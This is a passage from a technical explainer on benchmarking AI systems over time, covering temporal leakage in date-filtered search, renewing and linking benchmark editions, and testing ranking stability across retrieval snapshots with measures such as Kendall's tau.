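An evaluator without an archive might try to recreate an earlier version of the web with an ordinary search engine's date filter. Researchers who test forecasting on past events often do this, limiting the search to pages from before the question opened, which should hide the outcome.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether search engines' date filters keep out later information. For each of 393 forecasting questions, they ran 10 to 20 searches with Google's date filter and had a language model examine about 100 pages. They repeated the test with DuckDuckGo.

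| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the outcome or stated it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the outcome | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Later information can get past a date filter in several ways. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database of missile launches that had existed since 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. The dates on pages can be unreliable too. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by omission, as when a timeline of conflict between the United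 States and Iran runs to 2025 without listing a war.

El Lahib and colleagues tested whether leaks change scores by giving the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. They measured the average squared error (the Brier score), where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that stated or strongly hinted at the outcome, so searching helped very little unless the pages leaked.

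The size of this improvement is not typical of a date-limited test, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page stated the outcome and showed the model the leaking pages on their own. In ordinary use, a handful of such pages would be mixed with dozens of clean ones. But an agent that is better at finding the right page would then gain more from leaks, which a comparison could mistake for better forecasting. Leaks were also more common for older questions, affecting 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025.

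Removing every page with later information would still not recreate the old search results, because today's ranking determines which old pages appear first. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple keyword ranking or older retrieval models instead, and accept that these would find less.

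A copy of the web made on a known date is safer than a filter, because nobody can edit its pages afterwards. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) lets agents working on 26 engineering tasks search a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026 but gives them no other internet access. Researchers can test later models on the same pages. Cole and colleagues caution that the snapshot does not control what a model learned in training or how the search tool ranks results. A snapshot used to test forecasts must also predate the outcome, and few people will have made one in time. The surest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and score the answers once they have.

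### Choosing a design for the claim

The choice depends on what the comparison is supposed to establish.

| Claim | Design | What every system should share |
|---|---|---|
| This method is better than that one | Frozen collection | Documents, search tool, reading limits and, unless the model is what is being compared, the language model |
| This product is better today | Live runs in alternating order | Tasks, testing period and delay before scoring |
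| This system copes better with changing websites | Several rebuilt versions of the same sites | Tasks and facts, with training on the same versions |

A claim about a method should not rest on a live test in which each system uses its own search engine, because the engines may cause the difference in scores. For a claim about a product, the comparison should include both the search engine and the training cutoff, because the buyer gets both with the model. The product needs to be tested again once it or the web has changed much.

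Evaluators can use rebuilt sites to test how systems handle changes in design. To test how they handle changes in facts, evaluators can give each system two collections from different dates and compare how much the scores drop, as with Wikipedia snapshots in question answering. If the budget allows only one full comparison, evaluators can test all the systems on a frozen collection and then run a short live test on the closest contenders. This would show whether the choice between them depends on using frozen or live data.

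## Renewing a benchmark and keeping its editions comparable

A test of current knowledge does not stay useful for long, because its answers go out of date and its questions end up in the training data of later models. New questions solve both problems, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a score of 70% on the new edition may not mean the same as 70% on the old one.

### People who refresh the answers

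FreshQA keeps its questions and updates their answers. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) had researchers and freelancers write 600 questions of four types. Some answers never change, some change over several years (how many models Tesla offers), and some change within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). The remaining questions have a false premise (in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he didn't play).

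Each question has a date for its next review. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and they advise researchers to use the latest edition as soon as possible after its release. A question can also change type, so the test set's initial balance of 125 questions per type can shift. For example, the question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse had a false premise in 2023, but would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

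A copy of the FreshQA project's page on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists 54 dated editions between 26 February 2024 and 6 May 2025, most about a week apart. A FreshQA score reported without a date could come from any of them.

Updating the answers does not stop models from answering from memory. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, object that many FreshQA answers change slowly and predictably. Vu and colleagues give an example of how an outdated model can be right by luck. When they wrote their paper, *Succession* had won the most recent Emmy for best drama, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could give the correct answer.

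### New questions from the news

*RealTime QA* (2022) replaced all its questions every week. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues took about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, *USA Today* and *The Week*, and published them at 3 a.m. GMT each Saturday. They also searched Google for each question and shared the articles they found. Teams could submit answers until the next set appeared.

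Of the 1,470 questions produced in the first year, GPT-3 answered 66.5% correctly with articles from Google and 44.9% without any documents. Passages from the December 2018 Wikipedia did not improve on the score without documents, as GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly with them.

A single week has too few questions for a reliable comparison. At a score of 66.5%, 30 questions give a margin of error of about 17 points. Even six weeks of results can be misleading. Without documents, GPT-3 scored 39.7% over the first six weeks, five points below its score for the whole year. The later questions may have been easier for it, but with about 180 questions in the first six weeks, the difference could also be due to chance.

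*NeoQA* (2025) shows how hard it is to interpret a trend across editions. It added 660 quiz questions from January to September 2024 to the original data, and every model tested scored lower over time. *NeoQA* attributes this mainly to the models' ageing knowledge but warns that the questions may also have changed. Harder questions could also explain a drop across all models. Scores with the relevant article supplied are more informative, because harder questions should still lower them, while ageing knowledge should matter less.

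LiveNewsBench automates the work with software that takes major events from Wikipedia's current events pages and collects articles about each one from around 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires several of the articles, along with its answer. It later answers the question again from the articles, and the software discards the question if the two answers differ. A person checked the questions that passed all the automatic tests and rejected about 15%.

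The first release has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025, including 200 that a person approved. The whole release, which also has over 600 training questions and 170 validation questions, cost about $700. Zhang and colleagues promise quarterly updates.

### Questions from differences between snapshots

Changes to Wikipedia can also supply questions. *TemporalWiki* (2022), an early example, used the differences between four consecutive snapshots of Wikipedia and Wikidata, according to *TiC-LM* (2025). But an edit often changes only the wording, and a question about such an edit would have the same answer before and after.

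Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, filter out most of these edits. They compared monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024 in four steps:

| Step | What remains over the five months |
|---|---|
| A program pairs each changed sentence with its older version | 3,708,543 sentence pairs |
| Simple rules remove spelling corrections, changed pronouns, common rewordings, and pure additions or deletions | 943,142 pairs |
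| A small language model, trained on about 2,000 labelled pairs, removes changes that don't affect the facts | 133,973 pairs |
| A larger model writes a question with its old and new answers, and reviews the result | 101,253 new or updated questions |

For example, when an edit to Russell Westbrook's article changed his listed team from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets, the process produced a question about his team, with "Denver Nuggets" as the current answer and "Los Angeles Clippers" as the outdated one.

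Each month, the software also checks whether a changed sentence matches the evidence for an existing question. If it does, a model writes a new answer and moves the previous one to the list of outdated answers. By November 2024, the benchmark had 96,124 questions, and the software had updated answers 5,129 times. But the software skips edits that only delete text, so a stored answer can remain after editors remove the sentence that supported it.

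The method also selects only questions about facts that changed on Wikipedia between two snapshots, and almost a third of them are about sport. A good score on HoH therefore shows that a system can keep up with changing facts, but not that it answers ordinary questions well.

### Databases that store dates

TDBench generates both questions and answers from a database in which each row has a start date and an end date. A row might record that Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, use a rule called a temporal functional dependency to decide what to ask:

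$$X \xrightarrow{T} Y$$

Under this rule, two rows that are valid at the same time and have the same values for $X$ must also have the same values for $Y$. If $X$ is a country and a role and $Y$ is a name, the rule allows the United States only one president at a time. The software can then put the country and role in the question and use the name as the answer.

Next, it adds a condition on the dates, using one of 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one ending before the other begins. One question asks which Brazilian president's term ended exactly four months before 1 May 2019. The software finds the answer, Michel Temer, by running a query on the database, and GPT-4o translates the query into English. Kim and colleagues found 91.5% of these translations accurate. When a new president takes office, someone only has to update the database to update the affected questions and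 answers.

TDBench also checks the dates a model gives. For a question about a current office-holder, the model has to state when that person took office. Kim and colleagues report how often the answer is correct and how often both the answer and the date are correct. The table shows the results for questions about current facts, based on Wikipedia data.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and date | Drop |
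|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemma2-27B | 69.3 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 64.6 | 56.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.7 | 34.1 | 28.6 |
| Average of all eight models | 56.9 | 35.2 | 21.7 |

On average, scores drop by 21.7 points when the date must also be right. The ranking changes too, with GPT-4o leading Llama by 9.3 points on answers alone but trailing by 7.9 when dates count. A language model judged the dates, and a manual check found it 91.1% accurate, so judging errors could explain some of the average drop but not most of it.

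The check would help with cases like the *Succession* question. A model that names the right series but dates its latest win to 2020 has probably given an outdated answer that happens to be correct. A wrong date doesn't always mean outdated knowledge, though, since a model may correctly name the king of Sweden but give the wrong year for when he took the throne.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) stores a script with each question instead of an answer. When the test is run, the script converts phrases like "tomorrow" or "the past 7 days" into calendar dates and fetches the answer from a website. The answers stay current as long as the scripts work, but evaluators need to save each answer because the site may not show it later.

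### Which benchmarks are still current

It is hard to keep updating a benchmark as regularly as promised. RealTime QA's data end on 12 January 2024, and Kim and colleagues attribute the end of the updates to the cost of preparing questions by hand. The *relive-qa* page on the dataset site Hugging Face republishes the old questions and proposes using GPT-4o to write new ones from Wikinews.

FreshQA was updated for longer. The results site Wizwand lists an edition dated 24 November 2025, but there seems to be none from 2026. LiveQA, a dataset on Hugging Face, has more recent material, including questions about news from August 2026, such as the location of a new battery factory.

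| Benchmark | What a new edition changes | Latest dated material |
|---|---|---|
| RealTime QA | All questions | January 2024; updates have stopped |
| HoH | Adds questions and updates old answers | Snapshot of 1 November 2024, in the 2025 paper |
| FreshQA | Answers only | Edition of 24 November 2025 |
| LiveNewsBench | All test questions | News of November and December 2025, in the first release |
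| LiveQA | Adds questions from the news | News of August 2026 |

TDBench is not in the table because anyone with an up-to-date database can generate a new edition. It therefore depends less on its original maintainers than the other benchmarks do, but two groups that use it in the same month may have different questions.

### Linking two editions through shared questions

Schools and exam boards face a similar problem when two groups of pupils take different versions of an exam. One solution is to include some questions in both versions and use them to estimate which version was harder.

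Benchmarks can do the same if each new edition keeps part of the old one. *LiveBench* (2024), a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month. Consecutive editions therefore share about five sixths of their questions, and editions six months apart share almost none. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, still describes this schedule.

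In this invented example, two editions of a benchmark have 1,000 questions each and share 500 of them. System A was scored only on the first edition, and system B only on the second.

| Questions (invented numbers) | System A, first edition | System B, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 shared questions | 350 right (70%) | 380 right (76%) |
| 500 questions found in that edition only | 370 right (74%) | 300 right (60%) |
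| All 1,000 | 720 right (72%) | 680 right (68%) |

The raw comparison puts A ahead by 4 points. But on the questions that both systems answered, B leads by 6. To estimate A's score on the second edition, subtract B's lead on the shared questions from B's total:

$$\hat{A}_2 = B_2 - (B_K - A_K) = 68 - (76 - 70) = 62$$

Here $B_2$ is B's score on the whole second edition, and $A_K$ and $B_K$ are the two systems' scores on the shared questions. In the linked comparison, B leads A by 68% to 62%. The comparison also implies that the second edition is 10 points harder, since A would fall from 72% to 62%, and this difference hid B's advantage.

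The formula assumes that B's lead in points would be the same on the new questions. A common alternative is to assume that the ratio of the two systems' odds of a right answer would be the same. That gives A about 61%, so the choice of scale matters little here, though it matters more when scores are close to 0% or 100%.

Linking editions has its own margin of error, which depends on how many questions they share. Suppose that, of 500 shared questions, system B alone answers 60 correctly and system A alone answers 30. B then leads by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. With only 100 shared questions and the same proportions, the margin would be about 8 points, and B's lead could be due to chance.

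The calculation requires each system's result on every question, which many papers don't publish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA* page has these results for 94 systems and 7,877 items. But RealTime QA replaced its questions every week, so the weeks have no shared questions to link them. Linking two weeks therefore requires a reference system that ran in both.

### When the link breaks

The method works only if the shared questions have not leaked, their answers have not changed, and they resemble the rest of the test.

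Leaks are hard to avoid because the questions shared between editions are also the oldest. LiveBench keeps new questions private for a month, but they are public by the time they can link later editions. LiveNewsBench's test set covers the latest two months of news, and questions about older events go into the validation and training sets. Old test questions therefore become training material, which makes them useless for linking editions.

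A leak shows up as an unusually large difference between a newer system's scores on shared and new questions. In the invented example, B scores 16 points lower on the new questions. Suppose an older model, whose training data end before the first edition appeared, scores only 5 points lower. The new questions seem harder, but that explains only 5 of B's 16 points. If the other 11 come from leaks, B's true score on the shared questions is 65%, and A leads by 5 points after all.

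This check relies on the harder questions affecting the older model and B in the same way, an assumption that also applies to the control models Zhang and Stadie used for forecasting tests. If anything, B should know more about recent events, which would make its difference smaller. Maintainers can also keep a set of linking questions that they never publish, though testing a hosted model still means sending it those questions.

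Changed answers are a particular problem for benchmarks about current facts. In HoH's last monthly update, its software revised the answers to 1,828 of the 76,862 existing questions, or 2.4%. At that rate, about a quarter of the answers would change within a year. HoH selects facts that have recently changed, so the answers in an ordinary question set probably change more slowly.

If maintainers miss a change in a correct answer, recent systems will often give the same answer, which the benchmark marks wrong. Correcting the answer makes the new score fair but doesn't make it comparable with the old one, because B is then tested on a newer fact than A was. Only questions with the same correct answer at both dates should count as shared.

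This rule limits comparisons between FreshQA's editions. The editions appear to share nearly all their questions, but a fast-changing question is effectively new whenever its answer changes. The questions with stable answers could link two editions, but scores on them are a poor measure of how systems handle recent news.

Even if the answers don't change, one system may do better on the shared questions and another on the new ones. In the TempEL entity-linking tests, for example, newer training data helped mainly with new entities, so a link between editions based on the older entities would have missed most of the gain.

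The gap between two systems may change in a new edition if it varies by question type. For example, if B leads by 12 points on shared history questions but ties on shared politics questions, its average lead depends on the mix of questions, and a new edition with more politics would shrink it. Evaluators can check this better with any systems that have run on the whole second edition, by comparing the gaps between them on shared and new questions.

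Choosing shared questions in the same proportions as the whole test reduces the problem, but this has to be done for each type of question. LiveBench's second update replaced 132 of its 1,000 questions, including all those from maths olympiads, so although most questions stayed the same, none can link the two editions' scores on that task.

Editions that share no questions can still be linked through the editions between them, but each link adds error. If four links each have an independent margin of error of 3.7 points, the combined margin is about 7.4 points. Any bias in the links, such as from a small leak in each edition, may grow in proportion to the number of links.

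### Running every system again

Running both systems on the new edition gives a cleaner comparison, because they answer the same questions and evaluators don't have to estimate how much harder the new edition is. Leaked questions can still favour the newer system, so the questions should postdate both training cutoffs. The cost is usually modest for a test with a few hundred short questions.

Researchers can rerun an old system on new questions only while it is still available. Kasai and colleagues used a hosted version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since retired. Its answers to the 2022 and 2023 quizzes survive, but nobody can test it on newer ones. Researchers can still rerun models with downloadable weights, as long as someone keeps the files and the software to run them.

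Systems that search the web are harder to rerun even if the model is still available. Kasai and colleagues tested how delaying the search affected the score of GPT-3 with Google. The score held steady or improved for about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then fell substantially. The researchers allow a new system to be compared on an earlier week's questions only if it uses nothing published after that week's deadline.

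A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. When Vu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 26 April 2023, neither model could browse the web. By the time they published the paper that October, the latest versions of both could. In the same paper, adding Google results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy on FreshQA by 32.6 points under the more lenient scoring rule. A researcher who reran "GPT-4" later in 2023 might therefore have mistaken the effect of web access for a difference between FreshQA editions.

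Smaller changes can also affect the scoring. FreshQA's maintainers offer a program that uses GPT-4 to judge answers, and they recommended gpt-4-1106-preview over the later gpt-4-0125-preview because its judgments matched human ones slightly better. Scores on two editions may therefore differ because different versions of GPT-4 judged the answers.

Many papers don't give enough detail to rule this out. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 records. One, a study of software repair, gives the exact model version, o3-2025-04-16. Another, a paper on question generation, lists only "Llama 3.1 and GPT-4", with no exact version or run date. Even if a model called GPT-4 were still available, a new run could not confirm that it was the one used in that paper.

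An evaluator can detect such changes by asking the hosted model the shared questions again with the same settings. Ning and Li's audit can then be applied to the saved and new answers, using two runs from each occasion. If the answers differ by much more than chance variation, the service has probably changed, and the old and new scores should be listed as those of separate systems.

Maintainers sometimes stop testing old models even when they could continue. On 8 July 2026, Android Bench, a programming benchmark, moved to new testing software, added eight models and archived six, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). The changelog gives no reason for archiving them. Two of the six, GPT OSS 120B and GPT OSS 20B, have downloadable weights, so others can still run them. Anyone comparing an archived model with a new one should first check which software produced each score.

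When only some of the old systems are available, evaluators can rerun those and use questions that appear in both editions to estimate the scores of the rest. They can test the method by also estimating scores for the systems they rerun and comparing them with the actual scores on the new edition. If the estimates are off by 5 points on average, a 3-point lead for a system that wasn't rerun means little. A public ranking should mark estimated scores and give their margins of error, so that readers don't mistake them for actual scores.

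## Testing whether a ranking holds at another date

Running every system on the newest edition of a benchmark gives a fair ranking for one date. To check whether it holds at another date, researchers have to run the same systems on at least two snapshots. Most of the evidence comes from document retrieval, where several groups have done this.

### Counting the pairs that swap

The test has four steps:

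1. Keep the systems unchanged, and run all of them on each snapshot with the same questions where possible.
2. Judge relevance afresh for each snapshot, by the same rules, since old judgements favour systems that retrieve older documents.
3. Compare each system's scores on the two snapshots.
4. Compare the order of the systems.

The last two steps can give different answers, because a date effect changes the scores without changing the order.

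Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree by taking the systems two at a time. A pair swaps if one system is ahead on the first date and the other is ahead on the second. With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If $D$ of them swap and there are no ties,

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four systems make six pairs. If their order changes from A, B, C, D to B, A, C, D, one pair has swapped and tau is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The share of pairs that swapped is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.9 means 5% of pairs swapped and a tau of 0.5 means 25% did.

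*NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian test collection, follows retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees's convention that two rankings are equivalent in practice if tau is at least 0.9 and noticeably different if it is below 0.8. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites her observation that replacing the people who judge relevance generally leaves tau above 0.9. A change of date that leaves tau at 0.95 has therefore changed the ranking no more than replacing the judges might have.

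The convention is of little use when comparing only a few systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.8.

### Fourteen models and a reorganised code library

*Still Fresh?* ran 14 retrieval models on 203 Stack Overflow questions about LangChain. The models searched ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and in October 2025.

LangChain's own repository shrank by two thirds between the two dates, but most of the evidence had moved to other repositories. Of the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions, all but one still had a supporting document in 2025. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, while the shares of related projects such as LlamaIndex grew. For one question, about an error in loading PDF files, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, spread over six repositories.

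For each snapshot, the researchers used the language model Command A to judge which documents supported which facts. They then ranked the 14 models (91 pairs) on three measures.

| Measure | What it rewards | Kendall's tau | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Finding many of the supporting documents in the first 50 results | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Putting documents that support different facts near the top of the first ten | 0.846 | 7 |
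| Coverage@20 | Supporting as many of the facts as possible in the first 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

Only two models swapped places on Recall@50, both in the middle of the table. Stella 1.5B led the smallest Qwen3 model by 1.2 points in 2024 and trailed it by 0.1 in 2025. On Coverage@20, that Qwen3 model fell from fifth place to ninth, and BGE rose from ninth to a tie for fourth.

*Still Fresh?* concludes that the rankings are strongly correlated and that the benchmark is robust to changes in the documentation. By Voorhees's convention, this is true of the Recall@50 rankings, but the Coverage@20 rankings are noticeably different. The top model on α-nDCG@10 and Coverage@20 also changed, from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 2024 to the 4-billion-parameter version in 2025. None of these leads was larger than 0.9 points, so a developer could reasonably treat the two models as equal and install the smaller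 one.

The study's design may also have made the rankings look steadier than they are. Command A judged the documents in both years, using the same list of facts. If it tends to approve a certain kind of document, models that are good at finding such documents will keep their places. Four of the 14 models also helped select the documents for judging at both dates, which may have given them a lasting advantage.

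Keeping the facts fixed isolates the effect of the changed documents, as intended. It would be less suitable for Wikipedia, where the answers change too, and *Still Fresh?* suggests drawing up new facts for each Wikipedia snapshot.

### Web search from March to August 2023

The web search task in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* covers more systems and many more queries. The French search engine Qwant supplied monthly collections of web pages and its users' queries. Teams could develop their systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023, with 19 million documents and 119,341 queries. They then ran the systems on six snapshots from March to August 2023, with 14 million documents and 63,416 queries.

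A statistical model estimated from users' clicks which pages they had found relevant, so each month had its own judgements without assessors. The main measure was nDCG@10, which is higher when a system puts more of the relevant pages near the top of its first ten results.

Tau was 0.930 between the March and May rankings and 0.893 between the March and August rankings. If these figures cover all 44 systems in the results table, about 33 of the 946 pairs had swapped order by May and about 51 by August. Most of the order therefore held for five months, although the order of the leaders changed.

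| System (nDCG@10) | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| run1 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| qrel-boost | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| rise | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| BM25, for reference | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

The three best systems in August ranked in the opposite order in March. The order also reverses on nDCG@1000, which scores the first thousand results, so the reversal does not depend on the cut-off at ten. In March, run1 led rise by 5.9 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance with roughly ten thousand queries a month. The August gaps of 0.6 and 0.7 points are less certain.

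This reversal lowers tau by only 0.006, because it swaps just three of the 946 pairs. Most of the other pairs compare a strong system with a weak one and are unlikely to swap. Among the five best systems in August, three of the ten pairs had swapped since March, which gives a tau of only 0.4.

A variant called TauAP gives more weight to the top places, as *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) explains. For the system in place $i$ of one ranking, let $C(i)$ be the number of systems above it that are also above it in the other ranking. Then

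$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1$$

If the top three of 44 systems reverse their order and the other 41 keep their places, tau is 0.994 but TauAP is 0.907. If the bottom three reverse instead, tau is the same but TauAP is 0.997. TauAP is therefore more useful than tau to a reader choosing a system, and the scores of the leading systems at each date are more useful still.

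Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is even less sensitive to changes in ranking because it depends mostly on the wide spread between strong and weak systems. It rose from 0.954 for March and May to 0.965 for March and August, although more pairs of systems had swapped places by August.

### Scientific search, one month apart

The scientific task in *LongEval at CLEF 2025* used queries and clicks from CORE, a search service for open-access research papers. The first snapshot covers mid-November to mid-December 2024, and the second covers January 2025. Although the snapshots are close in time, tau was only 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped order.

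The top three changed completely between the two snapshots. Two systems from the OpenWebSearch team tied for first place in the first snapshot, with a score of 0.161. In the second they scored higher, at 0.220 and 0.216, but came seventh and eighth. The new top three were versions of BM25 that searched the full text of the papers. They had placed fifth, sixth and seventh in the first snapshot, and their scores rose from about 0.10 to 0.29.

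The one-month gap alone is unlikely to explain the low tau, since the web rankings held up much better over five months. The two scientific tests also used different queries, with 99 from the first snapshot and 492 new ones from the second. A ranking based on 99 queries is uncertain, and the new queries may have been for different kinds of paper. The low tau shows that the result from the first snapshot did not hold on the second, but not that the date was the cause.

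The 2026 edition of LongEval, the fourth, focuses on scholarly search, according to CLEF, the European evaluation forum that hosts it. Its three snapshots cover March–May, June–August and September–November 2025. Wu and Yang (2026) published the official results for their five runs and the two baselines in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*.

| System (nDCG@10) | March–May | June–August | September–November |
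|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text BM25 with publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |
| Full-text BM25 | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3, a neural retriever, on titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 |

Scores fell by 37% to 48% from the first snapshot to the last, but the order of all seven runs stayed the same apart from ties. The best system's lead over the BM25 baseline grew from 1.5 points to 4.0. However, five of the seven runs are variants of the same full-text system, so the results are weak evidence of how the whole field would have ranked.

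### Measuring against a reference system

*Addressing Different Evaluation Environments for Information Retrieval through Pivot Systems*, from 2021, proposed using a reference system, or pivot, to compare systems that ran under different conditions. Let $M_t(S)$ be the score of system $S$ at date $t$ and $M_t(P)$ the score of the reference. The relative improvement is

$$RI_t = \frac{M_t(S) - M_t(P)}{M_t(P)}$$

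Keller and colleagues use the change in this improvement between two dates,

$$\Delta RI = RI_1 - RI_2$$

It is positive if the system's advantage over the reference has shrunk and negative if it has grown. The effect ratio instead compares the two leads in points:

$$ER = \frac{M_2(S) - M_2(P)}{M_1(S) - M_1(P)}$$

A system that keeps its whole lead has an effect ratio of 1. With BM25 as the reference, the web search scores for March and August give these results:

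| | run1 | rise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over BM25, March | 94% | 73% |
| Improvement over BM25, August | 45% | 50% |
| Change in relative improvement | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Effect ratio | 0.43 | 0.62 |

BM25 fell by 10%, so a small part of each system's loss came from the test getting harder. The rest is specific to the system. By August, run1 had lost more than half its lead over BM25, while rise had kept about three fifths of its lead. The official figures differ slightly (changes of 0.466 and 0.215, ratios of 0.440 and 0.626) because the organisers left out up to 73 queries for which BM25 returned nothing.

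The names of these measures vary, so the formula behind any published figure is worth checking. In *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, the "RI" column in the tables of changes gives each system's own relative loss between two dates, without using a reference system. Wu and Yang use "ER" in one of their analyses for the ratio of a system's relative loss to the reference system's.

Comparing each system with a reference system cannot replace testing both at the same date. Suppose run1 had been tested only in March and rise only in August. Their improvements over BM25 would be 94% and 50%, so run1 would look far better, although rise beat it in August. The comparison with a reference removes the date effect that all systems share, but not the system-by-date interaction.

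The effect ratio is also unreliable when a system starts out level with the reference, because the divisor is then close to zero. One web system, a variant of relevance feedback (adding words from relevant pages to the query), was within 0.1 points of BM25 in March and 3.8 points below it in August. Its official effect ratio is 24.2, which wrongly suggests an enormous gain. In the scientific task, the leading system in January has an effect ratio of −3.6, which is negative only because the system went from 3.3 points below BM25 to 12.0 points above it.

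The choice of reference can determine whether a system seems to have gained or lost. In the scientific task, the reference was a BM25 run whose score rose from 0.135 to 0.172. OpenWebSearch's BM25-based system went from 19% ahead of that run to 26% ahead. But the three full-text systems that ranked highest in January are also versions of BM25, and against the best of them, the same OpenWebSearch system went from 58% ahead to 26% behind. A result reported "relative to BM25" is therefore incomplete without the settings and the text that BM25 searched.

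Keller and colleagues call the choice of reference a key question for further research. Earlier work on the method judged a reference by whether it ranked the other systems in the same order under different conditions. Until there is a better rule, researchers can repeat the calculation with a second reference of a different kind and see whether the conclusion changes.

### Standardised scores

Standardising the scores uses all the other systems as the reference. In the empirical version, which *LongEval at CLEF 2025* applied, a system's standardised score on a query is the share of participating systems that it beats or equals:

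$$z_{sq} = \frac{\text{number of systems scoring no higher than } s \text{ on query } q}{\text{number of systems}}$$

A system's overall result is its average over all queries. If one month's queries are harder and halve every system's score, the standardised scores stay the same.

In the scientific task, standardising raised tau from 0.500 to 0.587 and Pearson's correlation from 0.708 to 0.848, so part of the instability came from how raw averages weight the queries. A query on which a few systems score very high and the rest score zero can strongly affect a raw average, but standardising limits each query's contribution.

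In the web task in August, rise had the highest average nDCG@10, but qrel-boost had the highest standardised score, with run1 second. Presumably rise gained a lot on some queries, while qrel-boost beat more systems on a typical query. Both results are valid, because average nDCG@10 reflects the total quality of the results, while the standardised score reflects how consistently a system outdoes its rivals.

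Standardised scores depend on which systems are being compared. Two scientific systems with an nDCG@10 of zero at both dates still got standardised scores of 0.698 and 0.583, because so many others also scored zero on the same queries. A team that submits ten near-copies of one system would change everybody's score. A comparison across dates therefore has to include the same systems each time.

### Three collections with unstable rankings

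Keller and colleagues reached a less reassuring result. They tested five systems without adapting them to the collections: BM25, two systems that rerank BM25's results with neural models (MonoT5 and ColBERT), one that adds machine-written queries to each document before indexing (doc2query), and one that merges three ranked lists. They used three collections:

- TripClick, from a medical search engine, with the documents divided by publication date to imitate an archive that grows over many years;
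- the five rounds of TREC-COVID;
- three snapshots from an earlier edition of LongEval.

To see how much the search results changed, they compared each system's top 100 documents at the first and later dates by rank-biased overlap. If $A_i$ is the share of documents that two lists have in common among their first $i$, then

$$RBO = (1-\phi)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\phi^{\,i-1}A_i$$

The constant $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top results. Two identical lists score 1. For BM25 on TREC-COVID, the overlap with the first round fell from 0.76 in the second round to 0.18 in the fifth. On LongEval, the overlap was 0.59 at the second snapshot and 0.60 at the third, even though the third had lost more than half a million documents. So the number of documents that change is a poor predictor of how much users will notice.

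They also measured how far each topic's score moved while the old judgements stayed in place. If $M_j$ and $M'_j$ are the scores on topic $j$ at the two dates and there are $n$ topics, the root mean square error is

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(M_j - M'_j)^2}$$

Squaring each topic's change in score prevents a gain on one topic from cancelling a loss on another. By the fifth round of TREC-COVID, BM25's error was 0.43 on P@10, the share of the first ten results that are relevant, but only 0.15 on bpref, which ignores unjudged documents. Much of the apparent loss on P@10 probably came from new papers that nobody had judged when the collection began.

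Keller and colleagues ranked five systems at each date using judgements from that date. The order still "appears to be unstable" on all three collections. MonoT5 and doc2query tended to do best on TripClick and LongEval, but the merged lists overtook them on the later rounds of TREC-COVID. However, only some of the differences from BM25 on LongEval and TREC-COVID were statistically significant. Keller and colleagues do not report a tau, so the degree of instability is hard to compare with the other studies.

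### Why some rankings hold better than others

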